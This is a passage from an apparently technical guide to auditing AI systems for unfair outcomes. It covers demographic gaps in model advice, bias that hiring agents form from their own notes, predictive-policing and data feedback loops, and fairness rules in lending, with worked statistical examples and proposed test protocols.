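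Adding either an advantaged or a disadvantaged profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, and the accuracy of a twelfth changed significantly only with the advantaged one. Ten of the 11 became less accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. Most of that fall came from adding any profile, so the evidence of unequal treatment is the 2.7-point difference between the two profiles. Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, while Qwen 2.5 7B was more accurate for disadvantaged ones.

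The direction of the disparity also varied between models when they gave emotional advice. Compared with male users, non-binary users got worse advice from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and better advice from a version of Qwen 3 4B that reasons before answering.

These are turn-level effects with the memory held fixed. Real memories may contain much less information about a user's background. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave models a single earlier conversation before asking for legal, medical or financial advice. The models were poor at inferring the user's background, and the differences in advice between groups were minimal. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice best. Topic could still produce a gap between groups if, for example, women more often discussed subjects that led the model to give cautious financial advice. A test that changed only the name in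 the memory would not detect that gap.

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed 992 participants who talked to a model about their relationships in five daily sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model with no personal information, one with summaries of the participant's earlier sessions, or one with a profile from a survey.

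Participants felt closer to the model and rated it as more useful as the days passed, whether or not it had a memory of earlier sessions. In the conversation logs, personal disclosures increased faster among participants whose model had this memory. This matters for a fairness audit because disclosures become part of the memory. If one group tells the model more about itself, later advice to that group could differ more.

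The study does not show whether that happens, because Akbulut and colleagues collected demographic information but report the effects by condition and session, not by group. They planned for about 380 people in each condition to reliably detect a moderate effect. Detecting a difference of that size between memory's effects on two equally large groups would take about four times as many people.

In the first session, before the model had stored any memories, participants in the memory condition were already less inclined to take its advice than those in the control condition. The model's instructions on how to personalise answers may explain the difference. An audit of memory should therefore give every group the same instructions and vary only what the model has stored.

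### A protocol for salary advice

A careers service could use the following protocol to test whether its assistant leads women and men to request different salaries.

1. Choose the final outcome in advance. Here it is the salary that the user decides to request, in dollars. Also record the number of messages, whether the user returned to the subject of pay and whether they gave up.

2. Write 400 scenarios, each with a job offer, a work history and some private facts, such as a competing offer. The simulated user should reveal a private fact only when the conversation makes it relevant. A simulator that reveals everything in its first message would remove the difference between Anna and James.

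3. Run each scenario as a pair of conversations with the same first message and an empty memory. Give the assistant a woman's name in one and a man's name in the other, and let both run freely. Use several names for each gender. Hide the name from the simulated user, including any mention of it in the assistant's answers, so that the simulator's own stereotypes cannot create a gap.

4. Run some pairs with the same name in both conversations to measure chance differences. These can be large, because a small random change in an early answer can send a conversation in another direction.

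5. Set one stopping rule for every conversation. It could end when the user commits to a figure, gives up or has sent 12 messages. At the limit, ask the user for a decision. If the user gives up, record the employer's original offer. Never drop short conversations, because an assistant that discouraged women early on would then look fair among those who continued.

6. Measure turn-level effects separately. Stop a sample of conversations at fixed points, taking equal numbers from the women's and the men's runs, and generate the next answer several times under each name. Comparing this gap with the final one shows how much the course of the conversation adds.

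7. Analyse the final results by pair. Subtract the woman's figure from the man's in each scenario and average the differences. If they have a standard deviation of $5,000, 400 pairs give an estimate accurate to within about $490. Any analysis of individual turns must cluster the errors by conversation, and by scenario when it combines both runs. With eight answers in each conversation, treating them all as independent could shrink the margin to a misleading $170.

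8. Repeat a smaller set of scenarios with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend including both easy and hard tasks and checking whether the main conclusions stay the same. Recruit women and men, and randomly choose which name the assistant sees for each participant. This separates the effect of the name from differences between the participants themselves. Nobody can have the same conversation twice without remembering it, so these results are not paired. With 200 people for each name and a standard deviation of $8,000, the estimate would be accurate only to within about $1,600. That is enough to confirm a gap of $4,000, but not one of $1,000.

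9. To test memory, give each simulated user five sessions in a fixed order and compare the final salary requests with memory switched on and off. Cluster the errors by user, and report how many people in each group drop out if the test involves real participants. Clear the memory before the next user begins.

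## Measuring bias that a model forms from its own decisions

An assistant's memory can also contain the results of its own decisions. Suppose the hospital group uses an agent, a model that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, to recommend nurses for its wards. The agent keeps notes on how each new nurse performs and reads them before making its next recommendation. If the first two nurses from one college do badly, the agent may stop recommending that college's graduates, even if they are generally as good as other nurses. This bias would come from the agent's notes rather than its training data or the applications, so an audit before deployment could easily miss it.

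### Missing outcomes and lock-in

The agent's notes contain nothing about how rejected nurses would have performed. This is the selective labels problem, which also limited the mortgage repayment data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether they would have returned to court.

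Selective labels make some mistakes last longer than others. If an agent overrates a group, it will hire more of its members and their results will correct the error, but if it underrates a group, it will stop hiring from it and get no further results. Suppose people from two groups each succeed 80% of the time. The agent hires one person from each group, then always chooses the group with the better record. There is a 32% chance that exactly one of the two fails, after which the agent never hires from that person's group again.

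Researchers use "exploitation" to mean repeating what has worked and "exploration" to mean trying an option with an uncertain result. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a CV-screening algorithm that does both, though it is not a language model. It adds a bonus to the scores of candidates the firm knows least about. MIT Sloan explains that these candidates may have an unusual education, work history or demographic background. On recruiting data from a Fortune 500 firm, the algorithm improved the quality and diversity of the candidates selected.

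### The loop in predictive policing

The best-known example of lock-in comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied the vendor PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

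Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those records to the data used for later forecasts. The software's forecasts became increasingly concentrated in the areas it had already targeted.

Some critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that the researchers chose drug crime because surveys provide an independent measure of it, and that the feedback loop would occur even if the survey estimates were wrong. This answers the objection well, but the loop depends on the assumed 20% increase, and the study was a simulation in which no officers changed their patrols.

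In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed mathematically that a feedback loop can occur even when officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. In their model, an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

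If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, patrols in proportion to crime would split about 48 to 52, but in the urn model the split moves towards 0 to 100. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken this effect but do not remove it.

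Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding more records from the areas that police visit most. Suppose officers visit area A on 90 days and area B on 10, and find a crime on half of their visits to each. The records contain 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 4.5 each, which correctly shows equal crime rates. In a simulation with two Oakland areas, the correction reduced one area's share of patrols from nearly 100% to 57%, which is about the right share. The correction cannot help if officers never visit area B, because there are no records from B.

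The researchers note that hiring has the same structure.

### A hiring game with four equal groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models lock in to early results in a similar way. They adapted a psychology experiment in which the player is a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees one vacancy and four candidates, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player knows nothing else about the candidates. The player chooses one, learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so.

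Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this. The 20 jobs fall into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, running each one 30 times per type of prompt. The results of earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, so a model could use them without retraining on its own outputs.

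### Three measures of segregation

The stratification index measures how far each group is concentrated in particular classes of job:

stratification index = average over runs of [H(U) − average over groups of H(p)]

H(p) = −(sum over job classes of pⱼ × log₂ pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires in class j, and U is an even split across the classes. H is entropy, which measures how widely the hires are spread, in bits. With four classes, an even split has an entropy of 2 bits. A group split evenly between two classes has an entropy of −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1), or 1 bit, so it contributes 2 − 1 = 1 to the average. A group with all its hires in one class contributes 2.

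The other two measures use Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), here to compare distributions of jobs instead of scores:

between-group divergence = average over runs and pairs of groups of JSD(one group's jobs, the other group's jobs)

across-run index = average over groups and pairs of runs of JSD(the group's jobs in one run, its jobs in the other)

Random assignment scores above zero on the stratification index because each group gets only about ten jobs in a run. Ten hires cannot divide evenly among four classes, and chance usually makes the split more uneven than it has to be. For example, a group with 5, 2, 2 and 1 hires in the four classes contributes 0.24. The average over all random splits is about 0.25, which matches the score Wu and colleagues report for random assignment. With 100 hires per group, the average would be about 0.02.

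A tester who uses the paper's divergence formula may not reproduce its published values. With ten hires per group, random assignment should produce a between-group divergence of about 0.13, but the paper reports 0.29. The published values are probably Jensen–Shannon distances, which an appendix mentions. The distance is the square root of the divergence and would be about 0.30 here with natural logarithms. Any new score therefore needs a random baseline computed with the same code.

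The stratification index should also not replace selection rates, as two extreme cases show:

| Result after 40 rounds | Stratification index | Impact ratio across all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Each group fills all ten jobs in one class | 2 | 1 |
| One group fills all 40 jobs, ten in each class | 0, leaving out groups with no hires | 0 |

In the first case, every group gets the same number of jobs, but one group gets all the doctor jobs and another gets all the janitor jobs. In the second, three groups get no jobs, and the index does not reflect this at all.

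### Models segregated more than people did

The table compares random assignment, human players from the earlier psychology experiment, and the seven models that Wu and colleagues classed as frontier models.

| | Stratification index | Between-group divergence | Across-run index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.29 | Not reported |
| Human players | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
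| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Among the frontier models without built-in reasoning, the stratification index ranged from 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 72B, when it reasoned step by step, to 1.79 for Claude Sonnet 4, when it answered directly. The models also segregated groups when asked to resettle refugees in Canadian cities (an average index of 1.13) or assign conscripts to military camps (1.26).

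In every model family, newer and larger models had higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which implies that Haiku scored no higher than random assignment. A model that gave most jobs to one group could also have a low score, so Haiku was not necessarily fair. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

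Models with better scores on BBQ, a single-turn bias test, tended to segregate more in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw stronger conclusions from earlier results. That ability could plausibly also help them answer BBQ questions correctly, so better BBQ scores may not themselves cause segregation. Still, a buyer who chose among these models by BBQ score would have tended to get one that segregated more.

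### Did the bias form during the game?

The across-run index measures how much the jobs a model assigns to each group vary between runs. A model that had learned before the game to associate Tufas with medicine would tend to make them doctors in every run. If a model instead makes them doctors in one run and janitors in the next, the pattern must depend on something that happened during the run, such as an early choice that succeeded. Random assignment also varies between runs, so the across-run index has to be read alongside the stratification index.

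Most frontier models scored high on both. On the distance scale, a model that completely segregated the groups in every run, but matched them to jobs at random each time, would score about 0.62 on the across-run index. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 with either type of prompt.

In a version with real racial groups and stereotyped jobs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still segregated heavily, with stratification indices of 1.21 to 1.52, but their across-run indices were only 0.14 to 0.30. The models mostly repeated the same assignments from run to run, which suggests that those biases came from training.

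Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception among the results with invented groups. When it answered directly, its across-run index was only 0.30, so it often gave the same groups the same kinds of jobs. Wu and colleagues also asked models to fill single vacancies with no earlier rounds, then combined 400 of these choices for each model and prompt. Every stratification index was below the random score of 0.25, so they concluded that the models had no prior associations.

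That baseline is too high for this test because it applies to ten hires per group. With about 100 hires per group, chance would produce a score of about 0.02, or somewhat more if the model chose some groups rarely. Claude scored 0.234 when it answered directly, and Qwen scored 0.190, so some of their segregation probably reflects preferences they had before the first round. Gemini scored only 0.036 and 0.037, so the evidence that its bias formed during the game is much stronger.

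### What reduced segregation

| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Fell in most models, but often not significantly |
| Higher temperature, which makes answers more random | No significant fall in three of four models; Qwen fell to 0.91 |
| 10% chance of success instead of 90% | Fell, by very different amounts; Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 answering directly and 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning |
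| Different chances for each job, from 6% to 87% | GPT-4o scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning |
| Instructions to be fair, or statements about valuing fairness or diversity | Sometimes fell, but much less than with a diversity bonus |
| A bonus for diverse hiring | Fell below the random score for almost every model and prompt, though Gemini remained biased |

The diversity bonus was 1 ÷ (1 + the number of people already hired from that group for that class of job). The first Tufa hired for a class of job added one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. This rewards almost exactly what the stratification index measures, so the result mainly shows that models respond to an explicit incentive. When Wu and colleagues gave each group a class of job at which it was actually better, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. The bonus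 also requires the employer to consider group membership, which may be unlawful when the groups are real.

Adding information about candidates also reduced bias. In the refugee task, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant information reduces bias more than irrelevant information. But tattoo shape alone lowered the index by 0.44, about as much as age alone, so some of the reduction may come from giving the model any additional detail. Even with both age and education, Gemini and Claude scored around 0.7.

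### How much the game says about real hiring

Everyone in the main game has a 90% success rate, so any strategy produces an average of 36 successes in 40 rounds. A player who keeps choosing Tufas as doctors loses no points, so segregation is not evidence of poor play. It still harms the Wekis who could have been doctors, and the player has no reason to notice it.

A player could produce much of the pattern by choosing the same group for a class of job until a hire fails, then switching. With a 90% success rate, an average streak would last ten hires, and each class has only about ten vacancies in the whole game. With a 10% success rate, an average streak would last 1.1 hires. The lower segregation at 10% therefore does not establish that the models explored more carefully, because they may have had fewer successes to repeat.

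Wu and colleagues also ran a game in which exploration could improve results. Each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class of job and 75% in its worst. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, barely better than guessing.

This test was very hard, however. Even a player who divided hires evenly would see only two or three results for each group and class in 40 rounds. If that player then chose the group with the best observed record, they would be right about a third of the time, or about 39% after 80 rounds. The models did worse than that, but poor exploration explains only part of their low accuracy.

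Feedback in the game was also immediate. An employer may wait months to learn whether a nurse performs well, so an agent would have fewer results to act on. But the agent could react sooner to other signals, such as whether a ward manager accepts its recommendation, and those signals might reflect the manager's own bias.

Using invented groups excludes most existing stereotypes, but it leaves the models only a group label to explain success or failure. Real CVs contain many other details, and an agent could form a bias about any of them, such as a college, a postcode or a former employer. An audit by race or gender would detect such a bias only if the detail was more common among one race or gender.

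*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also reports that stereotypes emerged among interacting agents in a simulated workplace, across several models. Like the hiring game, this is evidence that the effect can occur, but neither study measures how often it occurs when agents recruit real people.

### Testing an agent with memory

The hospital group could test its agent before using it by having it hire fictitious nurses for intensive care, emergency, outpatient and long-term care posts. It would give every group of nurses the same chance of success in every post, similar to the success rate of its real hires. Three versions of the agent would then fill the same sequence of vacancies.

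| Version | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Empty memory at every decision | Preferences the model already had |
| Memory of its decisions, but not of the results | A tendency to repeat its own choices |
| Memory of both decisions and results | The additional effect of feedback |

Wu and colleagues tested versions of the first and third. The second matters because a model might keep choosing Tufas as doctors simply to be consistent with its earlier answers. If so, better feedback would not solve the problem.

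Each version needs many runs with different random results. In the hiring game, 30 runs produced confidence intervals of about ±0.09 for Claude and ±0.17 for Qwen. The tester can find the score that chance would produce by shuffling the group labels among the hires in each run and recalculating the index.

The test should also measure how the agent's memory affects new applicants. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) measured six models before any interaction, which provides a baseline for later changes. The hospital group could do the same, then pause each run after 10, 20 and 40 decisions to copy the agent's memory. It would test each copy on matched applications that differ only in group, calculate the impact ratio, and delete the copy so the test does not change the agent's notes. Repeating this with applications that differ only in college or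 former employer would help find biases about details other than race and gender.

Once the agent is in use, the hospital group can repeat the matched applications every month. If the gap grows, the agent's notes may show why. A note that "nurses from this college struggle in intensive care" is a problem if it is based on only two people. The agent might generalise less if its notes listed the number of hires beside every success rate, but the hospital group would have to test that too.

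### Recovering the missing outcomes

Matched applications show whether the agent has become less favourable to a group, but not whether its lower assessment of the group is wrong. To find that out, the hospital group needs to know how the rejected applicants would have done at interview. Suppose 300 applicants from group B meet the requirements. The agent invites 92 to interview, and 69 pass. The other 208 might all have failed or all have passed, so the pass rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 23% to 92%.

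If we assume that rejected applicants would pass at least half as often as invited applicants, but not more often than them, this range narrows to 49–75%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops more refined limits of this kind, which allow for decision-makers who have information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which data on selected people are enough for an exact estimate. One condition is that, among people with the same recorded details, selection is unrelated to how they would have performed. An agent that also reads free-text notes could easily violate this condition.

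Another common condition, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, is that everyone has some chance of selection. An employer can make sure of this with a lottery. Suppose 600 applicants across two groups meet the requirements, and there are 240 interviews. The agent fills 216 of them, and a lottery fills the last 24 from the 384 people it rejected, giving each a 1 in 16 chance. About 13 of the 24 would come from group B. If eight of those 13 pass, each result stands for 16 people:

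estimated pass rate = sum of (result ÷ chance of selection) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection)

= (69 + 8 × 16) ÷ (92 + 13 × 16) = 197 ÷ 300, or 66%

A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and each of the 92 people the agent chose counts once. Pooling all the interviews equally would give 77 ÷ 105, or 73%, but this gives too little weight to people the agent rejected. The other 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion, since their pass rate is accurate only to within about 26 percentage points. The hospital group would have to combine several years of results or run a larger lottery. It should also add the lottery results to the agent's notes, or the agent may keep making a mistake that its owner has already found.

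The lottery has an ethical drawback, because 24 people whom the agent ranked higher lose an interview each year. This is easier to justify near the cutoff, where small differences in scores may mean little. Randomising interviews is also safer than randomising jobs, since the panel can still reject an unsuitable nurse, but it shows only how people perform at interview. The panel should not know whom the lottery chose.

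The same experiment could do more harm in other fields. A lender that approves loans at random may leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. A hospital could not ethically send emergency patients away at random, but it could have a doctor examine a random sample of the patients whom the agent rated as non-urgent, while they are still in the waiting room.

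## Measuring feedback through training data and changed behaviour

An agent's notes can change its decisions within weeks, but other feedback loops may take years to appear. In data feedback, text or labels from one model become training data for later models. A model's decisions can also change what people do or cause them to miss a chance to become better qualified. An employer could stop data feedback by removing every model-written record from its training data, but applicants discouraged by the old model would still stay away. The employer therefore needs to measure the two kinds of loop separately.

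### Where a decision feeds back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | A group with low admission rates stops applying to a college |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
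| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model is trying to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| Model | The data for the next model | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |

Data feedback is in the last row, and the other four rows involve changes in people or their circumstances. Several loops can run at once. For example, if a speech recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, they may stop using it. The developer then collects recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for non-native speakers. Pagan and colleagues also find that some loops reduce bias, so an auditor should not assume in advance that a loop will increase it.

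### When models learn from their own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a developer keeps collecting data from the internet. In each round, people label some new examples and the latest model labels others. The developer then trains a new model on everything collected so far.

Their illustration uses photos of women who could be either nurses or doctors, with twice as many nurses. A model that always picks the likelier label calls all of them nurses, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses keeps the ratio unchanged. But random labeling would be right only 56% of the time, while always choosing "nurse" would be right 67% of the time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that amplifies the bias.

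Taori and Hashimoto define calibration error as the difference between the bias in a model's labels and the bias in its training data. If this error does not grow as the dataset grows, they prove that

total increase in bias ≤ calibration error ÷ share of new data that people label

With a calibration error of 1 percentage point, the increase can never exceed 2 points if people label half of the new data, or 5 points if they label a fifth. A screener that invites the highest-ranked applicants resembles the model that always outputs "nurse", so an employer that retrains on the screener's choices has reason to expect a larger error.

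In experiments on a set of images where half showed dogs, the calibration error was small, so the share that the model labelled as dogs rose only slightly over 90 rounds. It rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

The error was much larger for photos of activities such as cooking. In categories where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this share reached 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the distortion was therefore present before any feedback, and a developer who tracked only the changes between rounds would have missed it. The share labelled as men also rose in categories that were mostly men.

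The third experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled from likely words, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit. They had estimated the calibration error from the first model alone, which can understate it. The formula for the limit is therefore useful for planning but does not guarantee safety when the error is only estimated.

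### A teaching model of data feedback

A simpler formula shows why the share of synthetic data matters so much. It is a teaching model, and nobody has fitted it to a real system:

b(t+1) = (1 − m) × b(0) + m × a × b(t)

Here b(t) is the bias in the training data at generation t, m is the share of the data that comes from the previous model, and a is the factor by which each model multiplies the bias it learns. Suppose the human data have a gap of 10 points between two groups, and a is 1.2.

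| Synthetic share (m) | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 32.3 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 20.6 | 92.4 | None |

As long as m × a is below 1, the bias settles at (1 − m) × b(0) ÷ (1 − m × a). Once m × a reaches 1, which happens here at a synthetic share of about 83%, the bias grows without limit in the formula, although a real gap cannot exceed 100 points. After one generation the three rows differ by less than a point, so testing a single retraining could not distinguish a harmless loop from a runaway one.

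The runaway result depends on the assumption that models multiply bias. If each model instead added a fixed 2 points to whatever gap it learned, the gap in the data would settle at 12 points with a synthetic share of 0.5 and at 18 with a share of 0.8. It would level off for any share below 100%, as in Taori and Hashimoto's result. A developer can test which assumption is closer by training copies of a model on data with planted gaps of 5, 10 and 20 points, then measuring the gap in each copy's output.

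### Bias over generations of image models

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained long sequences of image classifiers, each using labels from the one before. In two tests, the classifiers sorted images of digits into two classes, and digit colour represented demographic group. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over 40 generations. In the harder test, the demographic parity gap and the largest gap in error rates each grew by about 20 points.

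In other experiments, each generation of models also produced the images used to train the next. In the experiments with celebrity photos, the smaller group eventually disappeared from the generated images. It was hard to predict which groups and classes would dominate. Using real data for half of the training set slowed the decline considerably.

The most useful finding for an auditor is that the classifiers' decline was visible only when Wyllie and colleagues compared them with the original labels. Compared with labels from its predecessor, each classifier appeared almost 100% accurate, with no gap in error rates. An employer that checks a new screener against decisions made by last year's screener could be similarly misled.

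Original labels can also be biased. When the researchers balanced the groups and classes in the training data for one of the digit tests, the demographic parity gap kept shrinking, but the gap in error rates grew after generation 15. Error rates are measured against the original labels, so a correction that departs from those labels can be counted as an error.

### Fairness collapse in a small language model

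Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether the same thing happens in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training. It either continued the opening of a real biography, so that about half of the text was synthetic, or wrote the whole text after seeing three examples.

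Some runs kept training the same model, while others used each round's biographies to train a fresh copy. To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated the gap in accuracy between men and women. They then took the root mean square of the gaps, which gives larger gaps more weight.

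| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Real openings, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Real openings, fresh copies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, fresh copies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

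The study's best evidence is the comparison with human text. In all four rounds where a comparison is possible, every model trained on synthetic text had a larger gap than the model trained on human text. Repeated training reduced general ability with both kinds of text. After four rounds, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 42% to 34% with real openings and to 35% with human text only. The gaps were 20.4 and 12.6, so the loss of general ability cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

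A few professions account for much of the increase. In the run that continued real openings with the same model, the model was 20 points better at recognising male attorneys than female ones at the start, and 49 points better after five rounds. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points. The alternative answer was "paralegal" for attorneys and "physician" for nurses, so the model increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals and male nurses for physicians.

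The measures sometimes give conflicting results. When the same model wrote whole biographies, its gap returned almost to the starting level by round 5. But its MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap probably narrowed because the model was getting worse for everyone.

Two stereotype benchmarks also moved in opposite directions in the run with real openings and the same model. The SoFA bias score doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of sentence pairs where the model preferred the stereotype rose from 58% to 61% in the first round, then fell to 56%, so a developer that tracked only CrowS-Pairs could have reported an improvement.

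Proskurina and colleagues give no error bars, and some gaps swung by several points between rounds. They describe fairness as declining while perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, improved, but they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. The model is also very small by current standards, and they did not filter the synthetic text the way a large developer might. The study is good evidence that data feedback can increase bias in a language model, but its numbers should not be applied to a large commercial one.

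### Predictions that change the outcome

Filtering the data cannot remove a loop that runs through people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They evaluate a model by its performative risk:

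performative risk of a model = its average error on the data that result from using it

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin.

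The coin example can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose 60% of group B and 40% of group A would default if a bank predicted a 50% default risk for everyone. For each percentage point the bank's prediction for a group rises above 50%, higher interest adds 0.3 points to that group's default rate. Each point below 50% lowers the rate by the same amount.

| Model | Predicted default (B, A) | Actual default (B, A) | Actual gap |
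|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 20 points |
| First model trained on those records | 60%, 40% | 63%, 37% | 26 points |
| Stable model after many retrainings | 64.3%, 35.7% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 28.6 points |
| Optimal model | 75%, 25% | 67.5%, 32.5% | 35 points |

If μ is the initial 10-point distance from 50% and ε is the response of 0.3, the stable prediction lies μ ÷ (1 − ε) points from 50% and the optimal one lies μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) points away.

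The stable model would pass any check of its accuracy by group because its predictions match what happens, yet the bank's own interest rates cause 8.6 points of the gap. The optimal model is worse for group B, and a bank that used it would widen the gap. It is optimal only in prediction error. Its average squared error is the lowest because it pushes the groups towards more extreme default rates, which are easier to predict.

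Repeated retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so each retrained model reverses the last. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that even a stable model can be far from optimal, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that some stabilising methods may increase bias.

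### A fairness rule that can hurt the group it favours

A bank might try to close the gap by lending to both groups at the same rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. They measured the average change in a group's credit scores after one round of lending:

average change = sum over scores of (share of the group with that score × chance of getting a loan × expected change for a borrower)

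Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower's score then rises on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to avoid losing money on average. Of every 100 people in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

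| Loans per 100 people in group B | Average change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | The bank's own choice, with no fairness rule |
| 40 | +12.0 | The group gains more than without a rule |
| 60 | +4.5 | The group gains less than without a rule |
| 80 | −3.0 | The group's scores fall |

A rule of equal lending rates helps group B if the bank lends to 40% of group A, but harms group B if the bank lends to 80%, because many of the extra borrowers default. Liu and colleagues found that equalising lending rates only among people who would repay can also help or harm, but in some cases it avoids a decline that equal overall rates would cause.

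The result also depends on whether the bank has judged group B correctly. If the 60 people who appeared to have a 50% chance of repaying actually had a 70% chance, the 80 loans would raise the average score by 15 points, and the bank's own choice would be the worst of the four for group B. Liu and colleagues confirm that fairness rules do harm in fewer cases when the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of who can repay before concluding that a fairness rule does harm.

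In Liu and colleagues' main model, rejection has no average effect on a person's score. This is reasonable for credit scores, since an unsuccessful application has only a small effect, but less so for hiring. A nurse who doesn't get a job misses a year of experience, which weakens the next application. Liu and colleagues describe how to add this harm to the model, which would strengthen the case for selecting more people.

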